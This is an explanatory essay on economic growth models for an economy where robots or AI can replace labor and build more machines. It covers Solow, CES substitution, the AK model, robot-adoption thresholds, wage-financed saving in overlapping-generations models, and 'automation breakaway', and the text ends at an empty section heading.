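# Economic growth when machines can replace all labor and build more machines

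## How growth models treat capital, labor and technology

Growth theory is the branch of economics that studies why output rises over decades and how long it can keep rising. Its standard models have two inputs, capital and labor. Capital is machines, buildings, roads and other equipment, which people make out of past output. Labor is human work, which factories can't produce. Many of the theory's conclusions about the long run depend on this difference, so a machine that could do any job, including building more such machines, would fundamentally change the theory.

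Jones (2026), in *AI and Our Economic Future*, writes that the US economy has grown steadily at roughly 2% a year for 150 years, and thinks it "distinctly possible" that automating intelligence would speed up growth. Working out how much growth might speed up, and along what kind of curve, requires a few ideas that economists had mostly developed by 1956.

### The production function

A production function is a formula that gives yearly output Y from the inputs used that year. Its simplest form is Y = F(K, L), where K is capital and L is labor.

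Economists usually assume constant returns to scale, meaning that doubling every input doubles output. Trammell and Korinek (2020), in *Economic growth under transformative AI*, illustrate this by imagining a second earth. If the planet were copied with all its workers and machines, total output would presumably double. Land, however, is much harder to copy than workers and machines. Solow (1956), in *A Contribution to the Theory of Economic Growth*, the paper on which most later growth models build, points out that assuming constant returns amounts to assuming there are no scarce inputs, such as land, that cannot be increased.

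If only one input doubles, output rises by less than double. A bakery with ten bakers and ten ovens gains something from an eleventh oven and next to nothing from a fortieth. These are diminishing returns, and the most common formula that has them is the Cobb-Douglas function:

Y = A K^α L^(1−α)

A is the level of technology, which covers whatever lets the same workers and machines produce more. The capital exponent α is the percentage by which output rises when capital rises by 1%. With α = 1/3, doubling capital multiplies output by the cube root of 2, about 1.26. Doubling output through capital alone requires eight times as much capital.

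The figure of one third comes from how economies divide their income between labor and capital. In a competitive market, each input earns its marginal product, the extra output from one more unit, because a firm that paid less would lose its workers or machines to a rival. Under constant returns, these payments add up to total output, so output splits into a labor share and a capital share. In the Cobb-Douglas case, the capital share equals α. According to Trammell and Korinek, the capital share in developed countries has historically been roughly constant at about one third.

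### Why capital stops accumulating

The Solow model joins a production function to an equation for capital:

dK/dt = sY − δK

People save a share s of output and turn it into new capital, while a share δ of the existing capital wears out each year. (Solow's own version counts output after replacing worn-out capital, so δ does not appear. His workforce grows instead, which spreads the capital over more people, and the equation for capital per worker comes out in the same form.)

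The table shows what happens at four sizes of the capital stock in an economy with a fixed workforce, L = 1, and fixed technology, A = 1. In this example, α is one third, the saving rate is 20% and the depreciation rate is 5%.

| Capital K | Output Y | Investment sY | Depreciation δK | Net change in capital | Growth of output per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.20 | 0.05 | +0.15 | 5.0% |
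| 3.375 | 1.5 | 0.30 | 0.17 | +0.13 | 1.3% |
| 8 | 2 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0 | 0 |
| 15.625 | 2.5 | 0.50 | 0.78 | −0.28 | −0.6% |

Depreciation rises in proportion to the capital stock, but investment rises only with the cube root of the stock, so depreciation eventually equals investment, here at K = 8. All saving then goes into replacing worn-out capital. An economy that starts with less than 8 units of capital grows toward 8, more and more slowly, and one that starts with more shrinks back to 8.

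Saving more raises output but doesn't keep it growing. With these exponents, output settles at the square root of s/δ, so doubling the saving rate to 40% lifts output from 2 to about 2.83, where growth stops again. Even if people invested everything, output would stop growing at about 4.47. Solow (1994), in *Perspectives on Growth Theory*, states the general result that a lasting rise in saving permanently raises the level of output but only temporarily raises its growth rate, so the long-run growth rate doesn't depend on saving.

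Better technology does get around it. Let A grow at a constant rate g. Output now rises even at a given capital stock, the higher output pays for more investment, and the resting point keeps moving up. On the steady path capital and output grow at the same rate, which has to equal g plus α times itself. Solving for it gives g/(1 − α), or 1.5g when α is one third. A growth rate of 2% therefore needs technology to improve by about 1.33% a year, and the remaining 0.67 points come from the extra equipment that a richer economy can afford. (The 1956 paper has a slip at this point and prints a lower growth rate for output than for capital.)

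In the Solow model, output per worker keeps growing only as long as technology keeps improving, and the model does not explain why technology improves. Solow grants that there is "some truth" in the complaint that his theory leaves the main cause of growth unexplained.

### When output can buy labor

The economy in the table stays at K = 8 because it has too few workers. Each added machine leaves less worker time per machine, and saving can't produce more workers.

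Solow stated in a 1956 footnote that in his model "capital cannot be used to produce labor." He was explaining why the economy never reaches steady balanced growth under some production functions, which seemed to contradict a theorem he and Paul Samuelson had proved three years earlier. That theorem concerned economies in which every good helps to make every other good.

If a robot can do whatever a worker does and a factory can build the robot, labor becomes a reproducible input. People can increase its stock by investing output, as they already do with trucks and computer chips, so an economy that saves can add to both K and L. Doubling both doubles output, whereas doubling capital alone raised it by 26%, and the diminishing returns that stopped growth at K = 8 disappear. Trammell and Korinek (2023), in *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, a later and shorter version of their survey,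 describe the change as machines that self-replicate. In the simplest case, A is the number of machines one machine can build in a year, and saving alone keeps output growing exponentially as long as investment exceeds depreciation.

Predictions of growth under full automation depend heavily on the assumption that robots can do everything workers do. Real machines replace people well in some jobs and poorly in others, and economists measure how well with the elasticity of substitution.

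### The elasticity of substitution

When the rent of a machine falls by 1% relative to an operator's wage, a workshop shifts somewhat toward machines. The elasticity of substitution, σ, is the percentage by which its ratio of machines to operators rises.

If σ is 0.5, a 1% fall in the price of machines raises the ratio of machines to operators by 0.5%. The owner then spends less on machines relative to operators, even though the workshop has more machines per operator. If σ is 2, the ratio rises by 2% and machines take a larger share of the budget. The two inputs are gross complements when σ is below 1 and gross substitutes when it is above 1. When σ is exactly 1, which is the Cobb-Douglas case, the shares of spending don't change. Trammell and Korinek illustrate the first two cases with household spending. Food is a poor substitute for other goods, so people spent a larger share of their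 income on it when it was scarce. Factory goods are good substitutes for handmade ones, so their share of spending grew as they became plentiful.

If σ, the elasticity of substitution between capital and labor, is zero, every machine needs exactly one operator, and a machine without one stands idle. If σ is infinite, machines and workers are perfect substitutes, so a machine can run without an operator and the owner uses whichever is cheaper.

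For growth the important thing is what happens when machines become very plentiful and operators do not. A CES function (for "constant elasticity of substitution") makes this easy to compute. With equal weights on the two inputs it is

Y = [½K^ρ + ½L^ρ]^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

Holding the number of operators at 1 and adding machines gives these outputs:

| Machines per operator | σ = 0 | σ = 0.5 | σ = 1 | σ = 2 | σ infinite |
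|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 4 | 1 | 1.6 | 2 | 2.25 | 2.5 |
| 100 | 1 | 1.98 | 10 | 30.25 | 50.5 |

With σ = 0.5, output never reaches 2, however many machines the owner adds, but with σ = 2, output eventually rises almost in proportion to the number of machines.

Solow's 1956 paper worked through a production function in which σ, the elasticity of substitution between capital and labor, equals 2. It found that, if people save enough, capital and output per worker rise without limit even without new technology. The rule that lasting growth requires better technology therefore applies only to economies where σ is at most 1. Trammell and Korinek interpret the evidence as showing that today's economy meets this condition. But estimates of σ are based on the machines people have used so far, so they provide little evidence about future machines.

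### Three growth paths

Once labor is reproducible, the growth rate may stay constant or rise, and different patterns of rising growth can lead to vastly different long-run outcomes. Let x be output or any other growing quantity.

**Exponential growth** has a constant growth rate g:

dx/dt = gx, so x(t) = x₀e^(gt)

The doubling time is constant as well. At 2% a year it is about 35 years, forever.

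**Double-exponential growth** has a growth rate that itself grows exponentially, say from a starting value g₀ at a rate γ:

dx/dt = g₀e^(γt)x, so x(t) = x₀ exp[(g₀/γ)(e^(γt) − 1)]

Doublings come faster and faster, yet x is finite at every date.

**Hyperbolic growth** occurs when the growth rate rises with a power of x itself. In suitably chosen units of time the equation is

dx/dt = x^(1+ε), with ε > 0

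To solve it, move everything involving x to one side, which gives x^(−1−ε)dx = dt, and integrate from the starting value x₀. The result is x^(−ε) = x₀^(−ε) − εt, and hence

x(t) = [x₀^(−ε) − εt]^(−1/ε)

The bracket shrinks steadily and reaches zero at t* = 1/(εx₀^ε), when x becomes infinite. Measuring time in years requires a speed constant c in front of x^(1+ε). Li, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *The Singularity Has a Distribution*, give the date for that version as 1/(εcx₀^ε). Since cx₀^ε is the initial growth rate, the blow-up comes after 1/(ε × initial growth rate) years. For an economy that begins with 2% annual growth, that is 50 years if ε = 1 and 500 years if ε = 0.1.

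All three paths in the table start at x = 1 with 2% growth. On the double-exponential path, the growth rate itself rises at 2% a year, and on the hyperbolic path, ε = 1.

| Year | Exponential | Double-exponential | Hyperbolic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 10 | 1.22 | 1.25 | 1.25 |
| 20 | 1.49 | 1.64 | 1.67 |
| 30 | 1.82 | 2.28 | 2.50 |
| 40 | 2.23 | 3.41 | 5.00 |
| 50 | 2.72 | 5.57 | infinite |

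The second and third columns are nearly the same for the first twenty years, and recessions and measurement error would make them hard to tell apart in real data. By year 50, the double-exponential economy is about five and a half times its original size, while the hyperbolic economy has no defined size. This is because the first doubling on this hyperbolic path takes 25 years, the next 12.5 and the next 6.25, so infinitely many doublings fit into 50 years. Doubling times also shorten on the double-exponential path, but far along it the nth doubling takes a time roughly proportional to 1/n, and the sum of those times has no limit.

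Trammell and Korinek call any growth rate that rises without bound a "Type I growth explosion" and use "Type II" for infinite output at a finite date. Other writers use "explosive growth" for any growth above 30% a year, which an economy can reach on any of the three paths.

In 1994, Solow criticized growth models that assume exactly constant returns to capital by showing that even a small departure from this assumption matters. He supposed that 1% more capital raises output by 1.05%, a difference from constant returns that statisticians might never detect. If net investment is 10% of output and the capital stock is worth about one year's output, output becomes infinite in about 200 years. If returns are instead slightly below constant, growth cannot last, and Solow saw no reason to expect them to be exactly constant.

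Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, shows that part of this knife edge comes from the choice of formula. Economists usually write the speed of growth as a power of x, and any power that makes growth faster than exponential makes it hyperbolic, so x reaches infinity at a finite date. If the speed is x log x instead, growth is double-exponential and x stays finite. Ord notes that this opens only a narrow gap between exponential and hyperbolic growth. He finds a much wider one by considering how long improvements take when AI systems improve AI systems and each round must finish before the next can build on it. If every round takes at least some fixed time, only finitely many fit before any given date, and x stays finite however large the gain from each. Li and colleagues reach the same conclusion for a fixed delay between making an improvement and using it. The same reasoning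 seems to apply to factories that build factories, since a factory takes time to build.

### What the infinity means

No economist expects infinite output. Solow says that calculations like his own 200 years "should never be taken literally". Trammell and Korinek note that basic physics rules out both infinite output and eternal exponential growth. They do take seriously an economy that follows one of these curves for a time, until production is limited by something the equations omit, such as land or energy. A hyperbola in a growth model is best read as describing such a phase. The phase could be short and still include a large increase in output because, as Ord points out, so much of a hyperbola's rise comes near its end.

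World population has already been through a phase of hyperbolic growth. In 1960 Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues fitted a hyperbola to 24 historical estimates. According to *Global Population and Carrying Capacity in the Anthropocene* (2025), the curve represented the data from 400 CE to 1958 extremely well. The curve reached infinity in late 2026. The three jokingly chose Friday 13 November, von Foerster's birthday, as the exact date, and Time magazine reported that he did not really believe population would become infinite. By the late 1970s population was visibly falling below the curve. In *The End of Hyperbolic Growth in Human Population and CO2 Emissions*, Yakovenko (2025) confirmed the hyperbolic pattern in the historical record and refitted the curve with figures up to 2023. His revised curve peaks around 2030 instead of reaching infinity.

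## Machines that replace workers one for one: the AK model

Suppose that a robot can do any job a person can do. An employer then cares only about how much work gets done and at what price, and yearly output is the sum of what the machines make and what the people make:

Y = AK + BL

Each of the L workers produces B units of output a year, and each unit of capital produces A. Trammell and Korinek use this case, in which σ is infinite, to introduce the automation of production in the September 2025 revision of their survey. Capital here means robots and everything they need to work, such as factories and power stations. People can turn one unit of output into one unit of capital, so if A = 0.5, a unit of capital takes two years to produce enough output to make another.

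### Growth without diminishing returns

Saving and depreciation work as in the Solow model:

dK/dt = s(AK + BL) − δK

Dividing by K gives the growth rate of capital:

(dK/dt)/K = sA − δ + sBL/K

The last term is the investment that comes from the workers' output. With a fixed workforce, it shrinks toward zero as capital grows, and the growth rate settles at sA − δ. A machine makes A units a year, people invest sA of them, and δ of the machine wears out. Each machine therefore adds sA − δ machines a year, however many the economy already has. If sA is smaller than δ, investment from the machines' output is too small to replace the machines that wear out, and capital stops growing at sBL/(δ − sA), much as in the Solow model.

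Workers gain nothing from this growth unless they own machines. One more worker adds B to output however many machines there are, so competitive employers always pay a wage of B. Total wages BL stay fixed while output grows, so the labor share, BL/(AK + BL), falls toward zero. Trammell and Korinek compare the arrival of humanoid robots to immigration. If immigrants have the same mix of skills as natives, wages don't change once the capital stock has caught up with the larger population.

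How quickly this happens depends on A and s. The next table shows two economies in which workers initially receive two thirds of output and 6% of capital wears out each year. A and s are both 0.5 in the fast economy and both 0.25 in the slow one.

| Year | Fast economy: output | Fast economy: labor share | Slow economy: output | Slow economy: labor share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 67% | 1 | 67% |
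| 10 | 7.9 | 8.5% | 1.43 | 47% |
| 20 | 54 | 1.2% | 1.87 | 36% |
| 30 | 362 | 0.2% | 2.32 | 29% |

The slow economy starts out growing at 4.25% a year, because the workers' output still funds most of the new machines. As the workers' share of output shrinks, growth falls toward sA − δ, which is 0.25%. After a century, output is 5.8 times its starting level. An economy without robots growing at 2% a year would have multiplied its output by 7.4 over the same period.

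Perfect substitution therefore doesn't guarantee speed. These are the long-run growth rates and doubling times for other values of A and s, again with 6% depreciation (the rates are continuously compounded):

| A | s = 0.25 | s = 0.5 | s = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.15 | growth stops | 1.5%, 46 years | 5.25%, 13 years |
| 0.25 | 0.25%, 277 years | 6.5%, 10.7 years | 12.75%, 5.4 years |
| 0.5 | 6.5%, 10.7 years | 19%, 3.6 years | 31.5%, 2.2 years |
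| 1 | 19%, 3.6 years | 44%, 1.6 years | 69%, 1 year |

Near the top left of the table, growth is very sensitive to A and s. Doubling either one raises the slow economy's growth from 0.25% to 6.5%, because depreciation had offset nearly all of its investment. Even if people consumed nothing, capital could not grow faster than A − δ. The forecast therefore depends heavily on A, which economists can try to estimate from records of what today's industries buy from one another.

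### Where the model comes from

*Do Mature Economies Grow Exponentially?* (Lange, Pütz and Kopp, 2016) gives the formula sA − δ and two forerunners that long predate the interest in robots. In 1939, Roy Harrod wrote growth as s/v, where v is the capital needed for one unit of yearly output, so 1/v is A. In 1946, Evsey Domar multiplied the saving rate by the productivity of investment, which is equivalent. Harrod also described a "natural" growth rate, an upper limit that depends on the supply of labor and that a robot able to do every job removes.

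Rebelo (1990), in *Long Run Policy Analysis and Long Run Growth*, traced the idea that "everything is capital" to work by Frank Knight and Everett Hagen in the 1930s and 1940s. His definition of capital included people's skills as well as machines. He studied taxation to understand why some countries grow faster than others for decades. In an AK economy, a tax on investment lowers the growth rate permanently, whereas in the Solow model it lowers growth only temporarily.

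Rebelo's more general result applies directly to automation. He showed that growth can continue without new technology if the economy has a "core" of capital goods whose production doesn't require, directly or indirectly, anything in fixed supply. Not every input has to be reproducible, and no single machine has to copy itself. Mines, chip factories and robots could form such a core if together they could make more mines, chip factories and robots. According to *Generic Analysis of Endogenous Growth Models*, a set of Johns Hopkins University course notes, any model in which growth lasts without relying on outside technological progress or a growing population must somewhere have constant returns to a group of inputs that can be accumulated together forever.

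Many economists distrust the AK model because, as Solow argued, it depends on returns to capital being exactly constant. In his lecture notes *AK and reduced-form AK models. Consumption taxation. Distributive politics*, Groth (2016) calls the model a thought experiment about "a fully automatized economy". He also sees no empirical basis for adding skills and machines together as "broad capital", which had been economists' usual defense of the model for economies that still need workers.

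The assumption of constant returns to machines is easier to defend in an economy with full automation. Machines do all the work there, so it follows from the usual assumption of constant returns to all inputs, with the same reservation about land.

### When the machines improve

Now let A rise at a constant rate γ, for reasons outside the model, so that A = A₀e^(γt). Leaving out the workers' output, which soon becomes negligible, capital grows at the rate sA₀e^(γt) − δ. Adding up that growth from year 0 gives

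K(t) = K₀ exp[(sA₀/γ)(e^(γt) − 1) − δt]

Apart from the depreciation term, this is the double-exponential path. If A improves by 2% a year in the slow economy above, it doubles about every 35 years, and capital growth rises from 0.25% a year in year 0 to 6.5% in year 35, 19% in year 69 and 44% in year 104. Output grows two percentage points faster than capital because each machine also produces more over time. In a Solow economy with α of one third, the same 2% improvement would produce steady growth of 3% a year.

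The growth rate rises over time at a pace that doesn't depend on the number of machines, so the path is not hyperbolic. Hyperbolic growth would require more machines to make A rise faster, for instance by doing research.

Trammell and Korinek give a reason to expect A to grow faster after full automation. Today labor is the scarce input, so inventors earn more by making workers productive. When machines no longer need workers, that advantage disappears, and inventors profit more by concentrating on making machines that produce more machines.

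### How much people would save

Assuming a fixed saving rate simplifies the model, but a higher A raises the return on saving, which could change the rate. People might save more because the return is higher, or less because they expect to be rich anyway. Economists usually resolve this by calculating the best saving plan for an investor with a very long horizon.

Each year, a unit of capital produces A and loses δ, so the investor earns A − δ on it. How much the investor saves also depends on the discount rate and on η. The discount rate is the percentage by which a unit of consumption next year is worth less than one now simply because it comes later. The parameter η measures reluctance to shift consumption over time. When consumption is 1% higher, an extra unit is worth η% less.

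Under the best plan, moving a little consumption from this year to next brings neither gain nor loss. Waiting yields A − δ more units, so each unit must lose value at exactly that rate. The discount rate accounts for part of the loss and growing richer for the rest, which is η times the growth of consumption. Hence

growth of consumption = (A − δ − discount rate)/η

Groth proves that in an economy of such investors, consumption, capital and output all grow at this constant rate from the start. The saving rate is therefore (growth + δ)/A. With a discount rate of 2%, η = 2 and depreciation of 6%, an economy with A = 0.25 grows at 8.5% a year and saves 58% of its output. With the same technology, it grew at 0.25% when people saved a quarter of output. With A = 0.5, the economy grows at 21% a year and saves 54%.

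If A − δ is below the discount rate, the investor lets the capital stock run down. Better machines can therefore give people a reason to save when they had none before. Trammell and Korinek illustrate this with a model by Korinek and Joseph Stiglitz in which machines last one period. If people value next period's consumption at 80% of today's, nobody invests until a machine returns more than 1.25 times its cost. When η is below 1 and growth is fast, the total value of the future can be infinite, and in that case there is no best plan.

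The formula also assumes that savers own the machines and plan far ahead. If saving comes mostly from wages, automation can reduce the income that funds investment.

When A keeps rising, saving can't fall fast enough to cancel the acceleration if η is constant and at least 1. As A grows, δ and the discount rate become negligible relative to it, so growth approaches A/η and the saving rate approaches 1/η. Investors with η = 2 end up saving half of output, and those with η = 5 save a fifth, however productive the machines become. Because the saving rate levels off while output growth keeps accelerating, consumption also follows a double-exponential path. Trammell and Korinek show that any upper bound on η is enough for this result.

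For consumption growth to stay steady as A rises, η would have to rise without limit as people get richer. With the discount and depreciation rates above, 3% growth requires an η of 14 when A is 0.5, about 31 when A is 1, and 64 when A is 2. At η = 14, becoming 1% richer makes another dollar worth about 14% less. People who already have nearly everything they want might behave like that, but they would have to keep becoming more satiated for as long as the machines kept becoming more productive.

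### When a robot becomes worth building

Robots that can do every job might exist for a long time before anyone uses them widely, because they cost too much. Trammell and Korinek work out when that changes. In their model production requires equipment and work, and either people or robots can do the work. A unit of capital can serve as equipment or as θ robots, so a robot costs 1/θ units. Writing T for the level of technology, Q for equipment and R for the capital in robots, with Q + R = K, output is

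Y = T Q^α (L + θR)^(1−α)

While there are no robots, one more unit of equipment adds αY/K to output. One more worker adds (1 − α)Y/L, and a unit of capital in the form of robots does the work of θ workers. Investors start building robots when θ(1 − α)Y/L exceeds αY/K, that is, when

K/L > (1/θ) × α/(1 − α)

With α at one third, α/(1 − α) is one half, so a robot is worth building once the equipment per worker is worth more than half the robot's price. If each worker uses $200,000 of equipment, investors will pay up to $400,000 for a robot that does one person's job. A robot that works day and night replaces about four people on 40-hour weeks, so it would be worth about four times as much.

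Full automation can come even if the price of robots never falls. Suppose a robot always costs $4 million. Wages rise along with equipment per worker, and hiring people becomes more expensive than building robots once equipment per worker reaches $2 million, ten times its present level in this example. At 2% annual growth, that takes about 115 years. If the price of robots also falls by 10% a year, it takes 19 years. Trammell and Korinek conclude that full automation eventually comes as long as machines capable of all work are possible at some cost, whether or not current economic data show any sign of it.

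Anthony Atkinson and François Bourguignon, drawing on Lawrence Summers, described a similar process. According to *Disrupted Development and the Future of Inequality in the Age of Automation*, the Solow model applies at first, so more capital per worker raises wages and lowers the return on capital. Beyond a certain point, investors begin to use capital in place of labor.

Past the threshold, investors divide capital so that equipment and robots earn the same return, and the production function becomes a straight line again:

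Y = A(K + L/θ), with A = T α^α (1 − α)^(1−α) θ^(1−α)

A worker now counts for exactly as much as a robot, or 1/θ units of capital. As in the simpler model, more capital no longer raises wages.

The growth rate doesn't jump when the economy crosses the threshold. In an economy growing at 2%, where α is one third, people save 20%, depreciation is 5%, technology improves by 1.33% a year and the price of robots is fixed, the model gives output growth of only about 2.9% fifty years after the first robot and 5.7% after a hundred. Growth rises slowly because the first robots earn no more than existing equipment does, about 12% a year before depreciation. Saving a fifth of that replaces about 2.4% of the capital each year, less than half of the 5% that wears out. Capital can keep growing on its own only once A reaches 0.25, which takes 57 years of technological improvement.

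Falling robot prices make A grow faster and push wages down. If the price of a robot falls by 10% a year after the threshold, A rises by 8% a year instead of 1.33%, and wages fall by 2% a year. In general, wages fall when technology T improves more slowly than α times the rate at which robots get cheaper. An employer won't pay a person more than the yearly cost of a robot, and that cost is dropping. Constant wages are therefore a special case in which robots get no cheaper.

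Prettner (2019), in *A Note on the Implications of Automation for Economic Growth*, had already studied an economy with these two kinds of capital: traditional machines and "automation capital" that replaces workers perfectly. He found that such an economy can grow forever without technological progress, and that faster population growth lowers its long-run growth rate. The second result makes sense if growth is measured per person, since more people have to share the existing machines.

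In Prettner's model, one division of savings between the two kinds of capital maximizes growth. Heer and Irmen (2019), in *Automation, Economic Growth, and the Labor Share*, object that savers can hold wealth equally well in either kind, so both must earn the same return in equilibrium, which Prettner's analysis doesn't ensure. They say this flaw invalidates his main findings. Lasting growth is still possible after the correction, because the linear production function above already assumes equal returns. With that function, equal returns also lead investors in the long run to the growth-maximizing division, with a share 1 − α in robots.

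The model fits history much less well. Prettner attributed about 14% of the recent decline in the US labor share to automation. Heer and Irmen calculate that the model predicts a much larger fall in that share over fifty years than actually occurred. So far, machines have not replaced American workers as freely as the model assumes.

### Automating only the production of machines

Factories might learn to build machines without people well before restaurants, schools and hospitals can do without them. Trammell and Korinek describe an economy of this kind, crediting Mookherjee and Ray (2022), in *Growth, Automation and the Long-Run Share of Labor*, with the point that machines making machines can drive rapid growth even so. Rebelo had used nearly the same equations in 1990:

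dK/dt = sAK − δK

C = [(1 − s)K]^α L^(1−α)

A share s of the capital makes new capital without workers. Workers use the rest to make consumption goods C. Capital grows at sA − δ, as before, but consumption grows only α times as fast, because the number of workers is fixed. With A = 0.5, s = 0.5, 6% depreciation and α of one third, capital grows at 19% a year and consumption at 6.3%. Capital doubles in less than four years and consumption in 11.

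Workers do far better here than in the economy where robots can do every job. They receive a share 1 − α of consumption spending, so wages rise by 6.3% a year instead of staying constant. The price of machines relative to consumption goods falls by 12.7% a year. This exactly offsets the growth in their number, and investment stays a constant share of total income. In this example, labor permanently gets two thirds of consumption spending and half of all income.

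Falling machine prices also make investing less attractive, because machines lose resale value. For the long-lived investor with η = 2, Rebelo's formula gives consumption growth of 10.5%, half the 21% in the one-sector economy with the same A.

Labor's share stays constant only if the consumption sector is Cobb-Douglas, meaning σ is exactly 1. If σ is above 1, labor's share falls toward zero. If σ is below 1, the shortage of workers eventually stops consumption growth, unless technology makes the workers themselves more productive. Trammell and Korinek think rapid growth with a steady labor share is possible but too dependent on this one case to rely on.

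Mookherjee and Ray's own model is more general and doesn't assume that machines can multiply without people. In one of their examples, robots are made from machinery and work, combined in a CES function with equal weights and σ = 0.5. One unit of human work then yields at most two robots, however much machinery there is. If a robot can do more than half a person's work, it can make more than one robot when given enough machinery. Robot production can then do without people, and the economy can grow indefinitely if some households are patient enough to save. If a robot can do only half a person's work or less, nobody ever builds one, growth stops, and labor keeps half of income. Lasting growth is therefore possible even when robots are considerably worse than people at making robots, and when machinery and work are complements.

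Mookherjee and Ray also consider goods that always need some human work, which might include live music and handmade pottery. Income still grows without limit as long as machines can take over the production of capital goods and robots. The goods that need human work become ever more expensive relative to other goods, and in the long run labor's share of income can't exceed the share spent on them. If buyers switch to cheaper goods as these prices rise, both shares fall toward zero.

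## Models in which workers' wages finance the machines

An AK economy grows at sA − δ only if people save a share s of all income, including income from machines. It can fail to grow if only workers save, to pay for their retirement, and retired people spend everything they own before they die. This can happen even when machines do every job and returns to capital never diminish.

Economists study this case with overlapping-generations models, in which young and old people live side by side. In the simplest version, which Peter Diamond published in 1965, people live as adults for two periods of about 25 years each. They work in the first period and save part of their wages, then live on those savings in the second.

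### Why capital stops growing

Every machine has to belong to someone. The old consume all their wealth, so whatever capital exists when the next period begins belongs to people who paid for it out of their wages. If L workers each earn w and save a share s of it, the next period's capital is

K = swL

The productivity of machines, A, doesn't appear in this equation. It could still affect capital through wages, w, but when a robot can do any job, wages can't rise above the robot's cost. Unless robots become more expensive, wages stop rising, and so does capital.

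In the fast economy of the previous section, where A was 0.5 and people saved half of all income, output grew 54-fold in 20 years. Suppose instead that people work for 25 years, save 20% of their wages, which are two thirds of initial output, and then retire. Each generation of workers then accumulates about 3.3 units of capital (25 × 0.2 × 0.67), ignoring interest on their savings. Output rises from 1 to 2.3 and stays there. If machines were twice as productive, it would level off at 4.

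Gasteiger and Prettner (2020), in *Automation, Stagnation, and the Implications of a Robot Tax*, proved the result for the economy Prettner had studied earlier, where savers choose between traditional machines and robots. Capital per worker is constant from the first generation that builds robots. If technology makes workers more productive every year, output per person grows at the rate of that improvement, as it would without robots. A longer working life doesn't help either, because even though people can reinvest some of their early returns in middle age, their children still start with only a wage.

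Gasteiger and Prettner stress that they don't expect automation to cause stagnation. They wanted to show how much a forecast can depend on an assumption about saving that makes little difference in most other growth models.

### When better machines make later generations poorer

The wage can also fall. *Smart Machines and Long-Term Misery* (Sachs and Kotlikoff, 2012) models an economy in which the young are unskilled and invest half their wages in machines and in their own training. Machines do the same work as the young, while skilled older workers benefit from having more of that work done. One unit of machinery at first replaces one young worker, but later it unexpectedly replaces ten.

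| | Before | When machines improve | Long run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wage of a young worker | 5.1 | 2.5 | 2.0 |
| Machines | 1.13 | 1.13 | 0.57 |
| Skills | 1.42 | 1.42 | 0.44 |
| Output | 18.1 | 51.9 | 22.7 |
| Consumption of the young | 2.6 | 1.3 | 1.0 |
| Consumption of the old | 13.0 | 49.4 | 20.6 |

(The last two rows follow from the others. The published figures fit a production function with an exponent of 0.6 on unskilled work, although the text gives 0.5.)

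People who are old when the machines improve receive a windfall and spend it. The young earn half as much as before, so they save half as much, and the next generation has fewer machines and fewer skills to work with. Output still ends up 25% higher than it began. Later generations consume 60% less in youth and 58% more in old age. Their lifetime welfare falls by a fifth on Sachs and Kotlikoff's measure, which gives the two periods equal weight.

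*Robots* (Sachs, Benzell and LaGarda, 2015) presents a simpler model, in which robots produce goods on their own and compete with firms that use workers and ordinary machines. Investors buy ordinary machines only if these earn as much as robots. Better robots therefore draw savings away from the machines that workers use, and wages fall. With a capital exponent of one third, doubling the productivity of robots cuts the wage by 29%. Later generations are worse off unless they save more than half their wages, in which case the higher return on their savings makes up for the lower pay.

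Wage-financed growth becomes possible again if people also buy something that robots can't make. In a second version of the model, consumers spend a fixed share of their budget on such goods, such as personal services. Once robots are productive enough to make everything else, all workers move into services. Growing robot output then raises the price of services, and therefore wages, so the young save more and buy more robots. If services make up half of consumption, the young save 30% of their wages, and the capital exponent in services is 0.33, then capital grows without limit as long as one unit produces more than about 7.6 units over a generation.

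Small and large improvements in robots can thus have opposite effects. In one simulation, two successive improvements lower welfare, a third sets off alternating booms and slumps, and a fourth starts permanent growth. The fixed budget share matters here, as it did for labor's constant share in the economy that automates only machine production. Sachs and colleagues acknowledge that the losses would be larger if demand shifted toward goods made by robots.

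### Breakaway

All these models assume that workers can save and that the owners of machines, as a group, don't. Edhan and Hellman (2026), in *Automation, Savings, and Breakaway to a Post-Labour Economy*, instead allow for saving from both wages and income from machines. They call AI that does people's work "artificial labour". It works like labor but accumulates like capital, because its owners can use its earnings to build more of it.

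Early in the transition, automation may need workers' savings while reducing the wages those savings come from. "Automation breakaway" occurs when savings from machine income can pay for further automation without any help from workers:

s_K Y_K + s_Λ Y_Λ ≥ T

Y_K is the income from ordinary capital and Y_Λ the income from artificial labor, and owners save the shares s_K and s_Λ of them. T is the smallest investment that keeps capital, artificial labor and AI capability from shrinking and also extends automation to new tasks at some required pace. In the simplest version of the model, the cost of a given advance is inversely proportional to the share of tasks that people still do. Automating another 1% of tasks costs ten times as much when people do 5% of them as when they do 50%. (The required pace may slow down near the end, which can keep this cost within bounds.)

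Edhan and Hellman give no numbers, so the figures below are invented to illustrate their condition. Owners save 30% of machine income, workers save 15% of wages, and 6% of machines wear out each year. The stock of machines is 200 at the early stage and 350 at the later one.

| | Early stage | Later stage |
|---|---|---|
| Output | 100 | 150 |
| Wages | 60 | 45 |
| Machine income | 40 | 105 |
| Savings from wages | 9 | 6.8 |
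| Savings from machine income | 12 | 31.5 |
| Replacing worn-out machines | 12 | 21 |
| Automating new tasks | 5 | 8 |
| Savings from machine income minus T | −5 | +2.5 |

At the early stage, the owners' savings fall short by 5, and automation continues only because workers save 9. By the later stage, the owners can pay for everything themselves. If they saved 20% instead of 30%, they would have 21 to cover costs of 29, and workers' savings would no longer cover the difference.

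Reaching breakaway doesn't guarantee growth, since T requires only that the stock of machines hold steady. Breakaway lasts only if each further step of automation adds at least as much to owners' savings as to T. Automation can add to those savings by raising output or by moving income from workers to owners. Edhan and Hellman show that moving income to owners can be enough to sustain breakaway even when replacing a person with a machine lowers output. However, profit-seeking firms would have little reason to make such a replacement, and the model takes the pace of automation as given.

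More artificial labor always increases owners' savings. It reduces total wages only if the elasticity of substitution between people and artificial labor is above 1/α, which is 3 when α is one third. Below that value, workers' savings grow too, so the economy can approach breakaway without the fall in wages that causes stagnation in the stagnation models.

When every task is automated and wear is the only remaining cost, the breakaway condition becomes sA ≥ δ, where s is the share of machine income that owners save, A is output per machine, and δ is the rate at which machines wear out. Whether the stock of machines grows or stagnates therefore depends on how much their owners consume. The overlapping-generations models assume that owners save none of this income.

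### How much owners consume

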